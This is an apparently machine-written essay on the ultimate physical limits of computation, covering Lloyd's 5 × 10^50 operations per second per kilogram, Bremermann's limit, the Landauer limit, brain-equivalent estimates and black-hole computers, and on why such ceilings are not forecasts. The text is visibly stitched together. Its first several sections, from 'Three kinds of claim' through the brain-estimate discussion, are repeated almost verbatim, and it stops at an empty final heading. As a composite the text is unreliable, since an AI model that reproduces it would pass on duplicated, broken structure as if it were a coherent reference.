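# Ultimate limits of computation and their misuse as forecasts of computing power

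## Three kinds of claim about future computing power

Physics limits how fast a given amount of matter or energy can process information. The best-known limit is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second for one kilogram of matter, which Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) for a hypothetical computer that uses all its mass-energy to compute. Writers on artificial intelligence and the far future cite this number, and related ones for planet- or star-sized computers, when they argue about how capable a superintelligence (a mind far beyond human ability) could become or how many lives the future could hold.

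The same number can appear in three kinds of claim. "No kilogram of matter can compute faster than this" is a claim about physical law, "engineers could in principle build a kilogram that computes this fast" is a claim about a design, and "our descendants will own such machines" is a forecast. Lloyd made only the first kind, and he warned that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", however clever the designers are.

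### Ceilings, design estimates and projections

A *ceiling* is a value that no system can exceed if the stated physics holds. The evidence for one is a derivation from accepted laws and an argument that the premises cover every possible machine. Deriving a ceiling doesn't require knowing how to build anything. Lloyd stresses that he cannot know the technology of the next century, but he can calculate with the speed of light, Planck's constant and the gravitational constant. However, a ceiling doesn't show how close anyone can get to it. If nothing can exceed 10^50 operations per second, then nothing can exceed 10^60 either, and someone who treats ceilings as forecasts has no good reason to prefer the smaller number.

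A *design estimate* is the calculated performance of a machine that nobody can build yet, although engineers think they understand how it would work. This kind of study is called exploratory engineering. A design estimate requires much more than a conservation law. The designer has to explain how the machine stores a bit, switches it, draws power, sheds heat and corrects its errors, and has to leave a margin wherever the physics is known but the engineering is not.

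A *projection* is a claim that computing power will reach some level, usually by a date or under a stated condition. The evidence for it is mostly about human activity, such as chip prices, the number of factories and demand for the output. Lloyd makes the same distinction when he calls Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computer performance every couple of years, "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". A recent example of a projection is Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), written for the think tank Rethink Priorities. Shiller starts from the AI chips that manufacturers now produce in a year, which together perform about 10^22 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, the usual measure of speed for such chips). He then varies the growth in production and in performance per dollar, and gets worldwide totals for 2050 from 10^23 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s. In a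 footnote, he remarks that a 512-fold gain in processing efficiency is very high but still well below physical limits.

That is about all a ceiling can do for a projection. Let *M* be the highest speed that any possible machine of a given mass could reach, and *A* the speed of the best machine that someone has actually built by a given date. Since *A* can never exceed *M*:

- a ceiling *L* means that *M* ≤ *L*, and therefore *A* ≤ *L*;
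- a sound design estimate *D* means that *M* ≥ *D*;
- a projection *P* means that *A* ≥ *P* by the date in question.

The ceiling *L* rules out any projection above it, but it cannot support a forecast, because *A* ≤ *L* would hold even if computers never improved again. A sound design estimate shows that at least *D* is possible, which is enough for some arguments about the far future. It still leaves *A* open, since people may never want the machine, may never be able to afford it, or may not last long enough to build it. A projection based on *D* therefore needs a further premise about motive, means and time.

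If someone finds an obstacle that the original calculation ignored, such as heat that the machine cannot get rid of, a ceiling remains true but becomes less informative, whereas a design estimate may be wrong. New physics, however, could raise a ceiling without affecting a good design.

### Operations, energy and heat

A bit is a unit of information that takes one of two values, 0 or 1. In the quantum limits, an operation is one change from a state to another, fully distinguishable state, such as the flip of a single bit. A floating-point operation, which adds or multiplies two numbers, is much larger because a processor builds it from many elementary logic steps. Its size also depends on how many bits represent each number. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip of 2024–2025, has a peak speed of 1.8 × 10^16 operations per second on 4-bit numbers and 4 × 10^13 on 64-bit numbers, according to Shiller's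 table. These speeds differ by a factor of 450 on the same chip, so a meaningful comparison between Lloyd's operations and a figure in FLOP/s requires a conversion.

Exponents also make large differences look small. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the ten orders of magnitude between 10^40 and 10^50 amount to a factor of ten billion.

Energy, an amount measured in joules, is also easy to confuse with power, a rate measured in watts, or joules per second. Lloyd's ceiling allows about 6 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule of energy present in the machine. The machine does not have to use that joule up. The separate limit that governs heat concerns power.

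The *Landauer limit* is the least heat that a computer can release when it erases one bit. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One watt is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per second. The B200 draws about 1,000 watts and performs up to 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so each operation uses about 80 million times the Landauer limit. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because part of the gap comes from the many bits involved in each floating-point operation.

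In the 1950s John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must dissipate at least *kT* ln 2 of energy. Rolf Landauer's 1961 result applies this minimum only to operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can always be recovered from the output, and in principle the operation can run without releasing heat. AND gives 0 for three of its four possible input pairs, so the input can't be recovered from a 0. The lost information has to go somewhere, typically into the random motion of molecules.

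Landauer thought that real computations needed many such steps. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to convert any computation into one that gives the same answer without ever discarding information, which is called *reversible computing*. Lloyd describes a reversible machine as borrowing energy from a battery, using it in a logic gate and returning it afterwards. Dividing a power supply by *kT* ln 2 therefore gives a ceiling on erasures, which is also a ceiling on operations only for machines that erase at every step.

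It is not yet clear how closely real machines can approach the ideal of computing without dissipating energy. Reversible machines approach it only asymptotically, and clearing their memory still takes energy, as the review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) points out. *A Compositional Account of Generalized Reversible Computing* (2025) addresses the problem that the usual theory rules out operations that circuit designers use. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) considers a designer who has no reversible gates and must ask how much energy the available devices dissipate. Reversible computing is still being researched, so a projection that relies on it needs separate evidence that somebody will make it work at scale.

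### From operations to minds

Many arguments then convert operations into a number of minds or lives by dividing a total by a *brain-equivalent*, the computing power assumed to match one human brain. In Shiller's illustration, if one digital mind needs 10^13 FLOP/s, then 10^24 FLOP/s can run 10^11 of them at once.

The divisor usually comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is required.

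Most estimates of this kind count the electrical pulses that neurons send one another through junctions called synapses. They multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which pulses arrive and by the number of operations allowed for each pulse. In 1989 Ralph Merkle took 10^15 synapses at ten pulses per second and got 10^16 operations per second. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations per pulse, to cover interactions within the branches of a neuron, and got 10^19. Carlsmith notes that such estimates share a method, so a flaw in it would undermine them all. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

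Carlsmith also used the Landauer limit as a cross-check. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain can erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. (Carlsmith quotes a 2016 calculation by Anders Sandberg that gives 1.6 × 10^22 because it uses less than half the correct energy per bit, but the difference hardly matters at this precision.) Carlsmith found the argument persuasive but not conclusive. One gap is that the limit applies to erasures, so converting it to a limit on floating-point operations requires a further assumption.

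An amount of computing power that is enough for a mind may be more than the mind requires. In Carlsmith's analogy, a builder who studies an old steel bridge might become confident that 100,000 bricks would suffice for a new one, and still have no idea how few would do. If *C* operations per second is enough for one mind, then dividing a sound design estimate by *C* gives a lower bound on the number of minds the machine could run, provided that both figures use the same unit. Dividing a ceiling by *C* gives no bound in either direction, because the best possible machine may be far slower than the ceiling and a mind may need far less than *C*. For example, dividing 5 × 10^50 by 10^15 gives 5 × 10^35 brains per kilogram, but it is hard to say what that number bounds, even before correcting for the two kinds of operation.

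Later work has not narrowed the range, and some of it supports higher estimates. In *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), researchers trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. A single hidden layer was enough when the simulation used the simpler kind of synapse, but a good match took five to eight layers once it included NMDA receptors, which respond nonlinearly to their input. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses such results to place the brain near the top of Carlsmith's range. I would not go that high, because a network that copies a neuron's every response may reproduce much that the brain's work does not depend on.

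## Three kinds of claim about future computing power

Physics limits how fast a given amount of matter or energy can process information. The best-known limit is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second for one kilogram of matter, which Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) for a hypothetical computer that uses all its mass-energy to compute. Writers on artificial intelligence and the far future cite this number, and related ones for planet-sized or star-sized computers, when they argue about how capable a superintelligence (a mind far beyond human ability) could become or how many lives the future could hold.

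The same figure for computing speed can appear in three kinds of claim. "No kilogram of matter can compute faster than this" is a claim about physical law, "engineers could in principle build a kilogram that computes this fast" is a claim about design, and "our descendants will own such machines" is a forecast. Lloyd offered his figure as the first kind of claim, and warned that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", however clever the designers.

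### Ceilings, design estimates and projections

A *ceiling* is a value that no system can exceed if the stated physics holds. The evidence for one is a derivation from accepted laws and an argument that the premises cover every possible machine. Neither requires knowing how to build a machine. Lloyd notes that he cannot know the technology of the next century, but he can calculate with the speed of light, Planck's constant and the gravitational constant. However, a ceiling does not show how close anyone can get to it. If nothing can exceed 10^50 operations per second, then nothing can exceed 10^60 either, and someone who treats ceilings as forecasts has no good reason to prefer the smaller number.

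A *design estimate* is the calculated performance of a machine that nobody can build yet, though engineers think they understand how it would work. This kind of study is called exploratory engineering. Besides applying a general law, the designer has to explain how the machine would store a bit, switch it, draw power, shed heat and correct its errors, and has to leave a margin wherever the engineering is uncertain.

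A *projection* is a claim that computing power will reach some level, usually by a date or under a stated condition. The evidence for it is mostly about human activity, such as what chips cost, how many factories exist and who wants the output. Lloyd makes the same distinction when he calls Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computer performance every couple of years, "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". A recent example of a projection is Derek Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a study from the think tank Rethink Priorities. Shiller starts from the combined speed of the AI chips that manufacturers now make in a year, about 10^22 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). He then varies the growth in production and in performance per dollar, and gets worldwide totals for 2050 of between 10^23 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s. He mentions physical limits in a footnote,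 where he says that a 512-fold gain in processing efficiency is very high but still well below them.

That is about all a ceiling can do for a projection. Let *M* be the highest speed that any possible machine of a given mass could reach, and *A* the speed of the best such machine that someone has actually built by a given date. Since *A* can never exceed *M*:

- a ceiling *L* means that *M* ≤ *L*, and therefore *A* ≤ *L*;
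- a sound design estimate *D* means that *M* ≥ *D*;
- a projection *P* means that *A* ≥ *P* by the date in question.

A ceiling can refute a forecast that exceeds *L*, but it cannot support a forecast, because *A* ≤ *L* would hold even if computers never improved again. A sound design estimate shows that at least *D* is possible, which is all that some arguments about the far future require. It does not determine *A*, since people may never want the machine, may never be able to afford it, or may not survive long enough to build it. A projection based on *D* therefore also needs a premise about motive, means and time.

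Mistakes also affect these claims differently. If someone finds an obstacle that the original calculation ignored, such as heat that the machine cannot get rid of, the ceiling remains true but becomes less informative. A design estimate that ignored the same obstacle may be wrong. New physics, by contrast, could raise a ceiling without affecting a good design.

### Operations, energy and heat

A bit is a unit of information that takes one of two values, 0 or 1. In the quantum limits, an operation is a change from one state to another, fully distinguishable state, such as the flip of a single bit. A floating-point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers, takes a processor many elementary logic steps. The size of a floating-point operation also depends on the number of bits used for each number. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip of 2024–2025, has a peak speed of 1.8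 × 10^16 operations per second on 4-bit numbers and 4 × 10^13 on 64-bit numbers, a 450-fold difference, according to figures that Shiller compiled. A meaningful comparison between Lloyd's operations and a speed in FLOP/s therefore requires a conversion.

Exponents also make large differences look small. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the ten orders of magnitude between 10^40 and 10^50 are a factor of ten billion.

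Energy and power are also easy to confuse. Power is energy per unit time, so one watt is one joule per second. Lloyd's ceiling allows about 6 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule of energy present in the machine, and the machine does not have to use that energy up. For heat, the relevant quantity is power.

The *Landauer limit*, *kT* ln 2, is the least heat that a computer releases when it erases one bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One watt is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per second. The B200 draws about 1,000 watts and performs up to 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so each operation uses nearly 80 million times the Landauer limit. Each floating-point operation involves many bits, which accounts for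 part of that gap, so the gap overstates the room for improvement.

In the 1950s John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must dissipate at least *kT* ln 2 of energy. Rolf Landauer's 1961 result is narrower, because it applies only to operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can always be recovered from the output, and in principle the operation can run without releasing heat. AND gives 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs. Nobody can tell from that 0 which pair went in, and the lost information has to end up somewhere, typically in the random motion of molecules.

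Landauer thought that real computations could not avoid a great many steps that discard information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to convert any computation into one that gives the same answer without discarding information, an approach called *reversible computing*. Lloyd describes the machine as borrowing energy from a battery, using it in a logic gate and returning it afterwards. Dividing a machine's power supply by *kT* ln 2 therefore gives the maximum rate at which it can erase bits. This limits its rate of operations only if it erases at every step.

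How closely practice can match theory is an open question. Reversible machines approach zero energy dissipation only asymptotically, and clearing their memory still takes energy, as the review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) points out. *A Compositional Account of Generalized Reversible Computing* (2025) addresses the problem that the usual theory rules out operations engineers use. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) considers a designer who has no reversible gates and must work out how much energy the available devices dissipate. A projection that relies on reversible computing therefore needs separate evidence that someone will make it work at scale.

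### From operations to minds

Many arguments then convert total operations into a number of minds or lives by dividing by a *brain-equivalent*, the computing power assumed to match one human brain. In Shiller's illustration, if one digital mind needs 10^13 FLOP/s, 10^24 FLOP/s can run 10^11 of them at once.

The divisor often comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

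Most estimates of this kind count the electrical pulses that neurons send one another through junctions called synapses. The number of synapses is multiplied by the rate at which pulses arrive at each one and by the number of operations allowed per pulse. In 1989 Ralph Merkle took 10^15 synapses at ten pulses per second and got 10^16 operations per second. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations per pulse, to cover interactions within the branches of a neuron, and got 10^19. Carlsmith notes that the simpler estimates share a method, so a flaw in it would undermine them all. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

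Carlsmith also used the Landauer limit as a cross-check. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and at body temperature erasing a bit dissipates at least 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain can erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. (Carlsmith quotes a 2016 calculation by Anders Sandberg that gives 1.6 × 10^22; it uses less than half the correct energy per bit, but the difference hardly matters at this precision.) Carlsmith found arguments of this kind persuasive but not airtight. One gap is that the limit applies to erasures, so extending it to floating-point operations requires a further assumption.

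An amount of computing power that is enough for a mind may be more than a mind requires. In Carlsmith's analogy, a builder who studies an old steel bridge might become confident that 100,000 bricks would suffice for a new one, and still have no idea how few would do. So if *C* operations per second is enough for one mind, a sound design estimate divided by *C* gives a lower bound on the number of minds the machine could run, provided that both figures use the same unit. A ceiling divided by *C* is not a bound in either direction, because the best possible machine may be far slower than the ceiling and a mind may need far less than *C*. Dividing 5 × 10^50 by 10^15, for example, gives 5 × 10^35 brains per kilogram, but it is hard to say what that number bounds, even before correcting for the two kinds of operation.

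Later work has not narrowed the range, and some of it points to higher values. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) describes artificial networks trained to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. A single hidden layer was enough when the simulation used a simpler kind of synapse, but a good match took five to eight layers when it included synapses with NMDA receptors, which respond nonlinearly to their input. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) concludes from this line of research that the brain belongs near the top of Carlsmith's range. That inference is shaky, since a network that copies a neuron's every response may reproduce much detail that the brain doesn't need for its work. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives values from 8.6 × 10^16 to about 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s,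 almost entirely above Carlsmith's range.

Estimates based on language models are lower. Shiller uses 10^15 FLOP/s for a whole human brain but also considers Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta with seven billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each word fragment, and 100 fragments per second, it needs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If a mind needs only that much, the same hardware could run about 700 times as many minds as the brain estimate implies.

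Modellers who need a single value mostly pick one and widen the error bars. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises Carlsmith's 10^15 by one to two orders of magnitude, arguing that the brain is unusually efficient, and allows for two orders of magnitude of uncertainty in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and calls the brain-equivalent a "deliberately rough yardstick".

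The spread is far wider for *emulation*, which means reproducing the brain's internal processes as well as its performance. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s from a 2008 roadmap, because nobody knows which biological details matter. It also finds that memory and the links between chips now limit large brain simulations more than processor speed does. Every two years, processor speed has tripled while the bandwidth of those links has grown 1.4-fold. Anyone who estimates how many minds a computer could run from operations alone therefore assumes that memory and communication will keep up.

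Carlsmith's estimate concerns inputs and outputs, and leaves out consciousness and moral status. An argument about how much work future machines could do can use the estimate as it stands, but an argument about how many lives a computer could contain also needs the premise that a system with the brain's abilities would be a conscious being with moral status.

These distinctions suggest an order for checking any very large figure for computing power. The first step is to establish what quantity the figure describes, which for Lloyd's number and the older limit that Hans Bremermann published in 1962 means going through the derivations. The second is to determine whether the figure is an upper limit or an estimate for a particular design, because published numbers for planet-sized and star-sized computers include both. The third is to identify what the calculation leaves out, chiefly heat, errors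 and materials. The last is to examine how an argument uses the number, whether the subject is superintelligence, simulated ancestors or the count of future lives. Some of these arguments need only a lower bound, and their proponents say so. Forecasting how much computing people will actually have is a separate task that has to start from other evidence.

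## How Bremermann and Lloyd derived their limits

Hans Bremermann and Seth Lloyd both divided the energy contained in a piece of matter by Planck's constant, *h*, which sets the scale of quantum effects. Their results differ by a factor of four, but Bremermann counted bits sent through a machine's internal channels, while Lloyd counted changes between distinguishable quantum states. They also used different physical arguments, and Bremermann's contains a mistake.

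### Bremermann's conjecture

Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, conjectured in 1962 that no data processing system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, including the mass of its power supply. He defined processing a bit as sending it through a channel, such as the connection between a computer's memory and its arithmetic unit.

Information needs a physical form, such as a hole in a punched card or the magnetisation of a strip of tape. Bremermann took energy levels as the general case because reading any signal seems to amount to measuring an energy. If a machine can devote an energy *E* to representing information, and can tell two levels apart only if they differ by at least Δ*E*, it has *n* = *E*/Δ*E* steps of energy to work with. A single component given all the steps can be at any one of *n* + 1 levels, so it holds log₂(*n*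 + 1) bits. Dividing the steps among more components increases the total. With *n* = 8, one component holds 3.2 bits, two with four steps each hold 4.6 bits, and eight with one step each hold 8 bits. The most that the machine can represent at once is therefore *n* bits.

To find *n*, Bremermann needed the largest possible *E* and the smallest possible Δ*E*:

- Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² gives the largest energy. For one gram it is 9.0 × 10^13 joules.
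- The energy–time uncertainty relation, Δ*E* Δ*t* ≥ *h*, gives the smallest difference. Bremermann took it to mean that a measurement lasting a time Δ*t* cannot separate levels closer together than *h*/Δ*t*.

The machine can then handle at most *mc*²Δ*t*/*h* bits in a time Δ*t*, a rate of *mc*²/*h*. For one gram, this is 9.0 × 10^13 / 6.63 × 10^-34, or 1.36 × 10^47 bits per second. Bremermann rounded up at each stage and got 2 × 10^47.

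Bremermann thought his bound was generous, because some of the mass has to serve as measuring equipment and because some readings will be wrong, so a reliable machine must repeat part of its work. When colleagues complained that the bound was too imprecise, he replied that it was valuable because it was universal, applying to both serial and parallel machines. He called it a conjecture because, he admitted, he had not followed up every ramification.

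One colleague, W. W. Bledsoe, noticed that the conjecture also limits how quickly a computer can fetch data from memory. A signal can travel no further than *c*Δ*T* in a time Δ*T*, so only matter within that distance can serve as memory. If the distance is short enough, there is too little matter to handle even two bits in the time available. For materials of up to 20 grams per cubic centimetre, the shortest possible access time is about 10^-20 seconds. A parallel machine can make many such accesses at once, but a strictly serial one has to wait for each.

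Bremermann's derivation misuses the uncertainty relation. The relation limits how quickly a system with an uncertain energy can change into a distinguishable state. As Lloyd points out, it does not set a minimum time for measuring an energy to a given accuracy, a reading that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had refuted in 1961. Bremermann's number is still roughly right, but a different argument now supports it.

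### Why Bremermann expected little from speed

Bremermann used his limit to argue against relying on faster computers. He cited an estimate by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. A computer with the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10^27 grams, could process 1.2 × 10^75 bits per second at Bremermann's limit. Even at one bit per sequence, the computer would need about 3 × 10^37 years to go through them all. Pattern recognition looked worse, because a mosaic of 100 × 100 cells, each black or white, has 2^10,000 possible patterns, or about 10^3000.

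A problem with *n* yes-or-no variables has 2^*n* candidate solutions, so each extra variable doubles the number to check. Thirty variables give about a billion candidates, and 300 give 2 × 10^90, which would take the Earth-sized computer 54 million years to check. Increasing the speed from a million candidates per second to 2 × 10^47 per second would allow only 137 more variables in the same time.

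Bremermann concluded that such problems "will not be solved by sheer data processing quantity". Theorem proving and pattern recognition would require better methods, including heuristics, which are rules for discarding unpromising possibilities without examining them. For such problems, he thought the computers of 1962 were "about as fast as they ever will be". He applied the same reasoning to evolution. Ten thousand genes with two variants each allow about 10^3000 combinations, so natural selection cannot have found good ones by trying them all.

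His advice has held up well for chess, where programs now beat every human player while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. But that success also shows that the limit is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty, because it rules out only methods that need too many steps, and there may be a shorter one.

Proving that no shorter method exists is much harder. The 2015 post *transcomputational problems*, on the computer science blog Gödel's Lost Letter, describes one such result. Larry Stockmeyer proved that any logic circuit that decides a certain class of formulas of at most 640 characters must have more gates than the observable universe has atoms. His proof does not rule out a small program that solves every such formula anyone will actually write down. The post leaves open what realistic limits of Bremermann's type would look like today.

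Quantum computing weakens Bremermann's argument further, because he assumed that each possibility requires at least one bit of processing. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that can search *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps. For 300 variables that is roughly 10^45 steps. Even if each step took a thousand operations, one kilogram running at Lloyd's limit would finish in a few milliseconds. Grover's method would still need about 10^1500 steps for the mosaic, so Bremermann's conclusion survives for large enough problems. (The same arithmetic comes up in discussions of how long an encryption key should be.)

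### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Lloyd based his derivation on a theorem that Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin published in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). By this theorem, a quantum system with average energy *E* above its ground state (its state of lowest energy) takes a time of at least *h*/4*E* to reach an orthogonal state, meaning one that is fully distinguishable from its present state.

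The proof is short. Any quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies. Let *p*ₙ be the probability of finding the system with energy *E*ₙ, measured from the ground state. Over time, the phase of each component rotates at a rate proportional to its energy, while the probabilities stay the same. The overlap between the state at time *t* and the starting state is

*S*(*t*) = Σ *p*ₙ exp(−*iE*ₙ*t*/ħ), where ħ = *h*/2π.

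The two states are orthogonal when *S*(*t*) = 0. Both Σ *p*ₙ cos(*E*ₙ*t*/ħ) and Σ *p*ₙ sin(*E*ₙ*t*/ħ) must then be zero. Now for every *x* ≥ 0,

cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*).

Setting *x* = *E*ₙ*t*/ħ, multiplying by *p*ₙ and adding up over all the energies gives

Σ *p*ₙ cos(*E*ₙ*t*/ħ) ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*Et*/ħ) − (2/π) Σ *p*ₙ sin(*E*ₙ*t*/ħ).

When the states are orthogonal, both sums vanish and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/πħ. Therefore *t* ≥ πħ/2*E*, which equals *h*/4*E*. The inequality for the cosine fails for some negative *x*, so the theorem has to measure energy upwards from the ground state.

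A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can reach this minimum. Suppose it has two energy levels, 0 and 2*E*, and starts in an equal combination of them, so its average energy is *E*. After a time *h*/4*E*, the two components are exactly out of step, and the qubit has flipped from 0 to 1.

A related result replaces the average energy with the spread in energy, Δ*E*, and gives a minimum time of *h*/4Δ*E*. Both limits apply, so a system with a large average energy is still slow if Δ*E* is very small.

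### From one gate to a kilogram

Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre, which he called the *ultimate laptop*. He divided its energy among its logic gates. A gate with energy *E*ᵢ can perform at most 4*E*ᵢ/*h* operations per second, so a machine with total energy *E* can perform at most 4*E*/*h*. This total does not depend on the number of gates, because with ten times as many gates, each has a tenth of the energy and runs at a tenth of the speed.

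If the whole mass of the machine is available as energy, then *E* = *mc*² = 8.9874 × 10^16 joules, about as much as a 21-megaton explosion releases. The limit is therefore

4*E*/*h* = 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second.

Lloyd's limit is exactly four times *mc*²/*h*, Bremermann's value before rounding. In *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001), a talk that the online magazine Edge published, Lloyd rounds it up to 10^51, almost double the calculated figure.

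Readers may also come across half this figure, 2.7129 × 10^50 operations per second, which Lloyd gave in the second preprint version of the paper, *Physical limits to computation* (1999). A qubit flipping back and forth between two states can flip every *h*/4*E*, but a system moving through a long sequence of mutually distinguishable states needs *h*/2*E* for each step. In the preprint, Lloyd treated a computation as one long sequence of this kind. In the published paper, he counted simple logic operations such as NOT and AND, which can run at the faster rate, and noted that operations involving more quantum states run at half that rate. Only the definition of an operation changed between the two versions. The calculated speed therefore depends partly on what counts as an operation, though a factor of two is small next to the other uncertainties.

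Some laboratory devices already run at the maximum theoretical speed for the energy they use. In quantum computers based on nuclear magnetic resonance, a bit is the direction of a nuclear spin in a magnetic field, and the spin flips in the minimum time, *h*/4*E*, where *E* is the energy of its interaction with the field. These machines are slow because that energy is tiny compared with the mass-energy of the nucleus. Lloyd mentions them as a reason not to dismiss physical limits as unattainable. They show that the minimum time is attainable, but are not evidence that anyone could compute with the whole mass-energy of a kilogram.

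Conventional computers lose in two ways, according to Lloyd. Nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, and they use billions of electrons to register a single bit. He also estimated what a kilogram could do if it remained ordinary matter. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored a bit, and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic, each bit could take part in about 10^15 operations per second, for a total of 10^40. This is ten orders of magnitude below the headline figure. It is closer to a design estimate than to a ceiling, although Lloyd did not work out a design. He did note that getting data in and out would be a problem. At 10^12 bits per second, transferring the contents of a memory of 10^23 bits would take about 3,000 years. (Lloyd's own figure is 10,000.)

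### Memory and the black-hole computer

A computer's maximum memory depends on its volume, unlike its maximum speed. A system with *W* distinguishable states can store log₂ *W* bits. Since thermodynamic entropy is *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, the largest possible memory is the largest possible entropy divided by *k* ln 2.

Calculating that entropy exactly would require a complete theory of matter and gravity, so Lloyd borrowed an approximation from cosmology. He treated the litre as if it contained nothing but light in thermal equilibrium, with a total energy of *mc*². The energy of such light is

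*E* = π²*V*(*kT*)⁴ / 15ħ³*c*³.

Putting in *V* = 10^-3 cubic metres and solving for the temperature gives *T* = 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. The entropy is 4*E*/3*T*, or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, and dividing it by *k* ln 2 gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits.

The high temperature can be misleading, because a working computer has to be in one precisely controlled state and so its actual entropy is zero. But if it uses its whole memory efficiently, its contents look random to an outsider. The outsider would see something like a plasma at a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion.

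Lloyd's memory figure is an estimate rather than an upper limit. It counts only light, and other kinds of particle would add further states, so it underestimates the maximum. The error is probably small, because the entropy grows only as the fourth root of the number of particle types, so 10,000 times as many types would raise it only tenfold. A result by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein gives a true upper limit, which is that the entropy of any object of radius *R* and energy *E* is at most 2π*kER*/ħ*c*. For one kilogram in a sphere of one litre, this is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits, nearly 10^11 times Lloyd's estimate.

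At full memory, each bit of the ultimate laptop flips about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. In the 3.3 × 10^-10 seconds light takes to cross ten centimetres, each bit flips more than eight billion times. The machine can therefore reach its full speed only on problems that split into a huge number of nearly independent parts. Compressing it would shorten the distances and make it better at serial work, but would also reduce its memory. Expanding it would have the opposite effect.

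Lloyd's preprint compares the same kilogram at three volumes. The flip rates in every row of this table use the published speed of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

| One kilogram as | Volume (m³) | Temperature (K) | Memory (bits) | Flips per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very thin radiation | 1.7 × 10^30 | 2.9 | about 4 × 10^39 | about 10^11 |
| Ultimate laptop | 10^-3 | 5.9 × 10^8 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
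| Black hole | 1.4 × 10^-80 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^34 |

The last machine is as small as a kilogram can get, whereas the first would be about ten times as wide as the Sun. An object that shrinks to its Schwarzschild radius, 2*Gm*/*c*², becomes a black hole, and for one kilogram that radius is 1.485 × 10^-27 metres. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, which in this case allows 3.827 × 10^16 bits, or 4.8 petabytes, less than ordinary data centres hold. A bit flips in roughly the time light takes to travel round the hole, so every bit can influence every other within about one operation, and the computation is almost completely serial.

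A black hole of this mass would evaporate in only about 10^-19 seconds by emitting Hawking radiation, which quantum theory predicts for all black holes. In that time it could perform up to about 10^32 operations. Lloyd called the corresponding figure a lower bound in the preprint but an upper bound in the published paper. The published version is correct, since the hole evaporates faster if there are more types of particle.

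Using the black hole as a computer also requires that the information used to form it come back out in its radiation. When Lloyd wrote, Stephen Hawking had bet John Preskill that it does not. Lloyd assumed for his calculation that Preskill was right, and acknowledged in the preprint that nobody could program a black hole if Hawking were right. Hawking conceded in 2004, but physicists still disagree about how the information gets out. Even if it does, the user would have to decode it from the radiation released as the hole explodes.

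### Lloyd's qualifications and his 250 years

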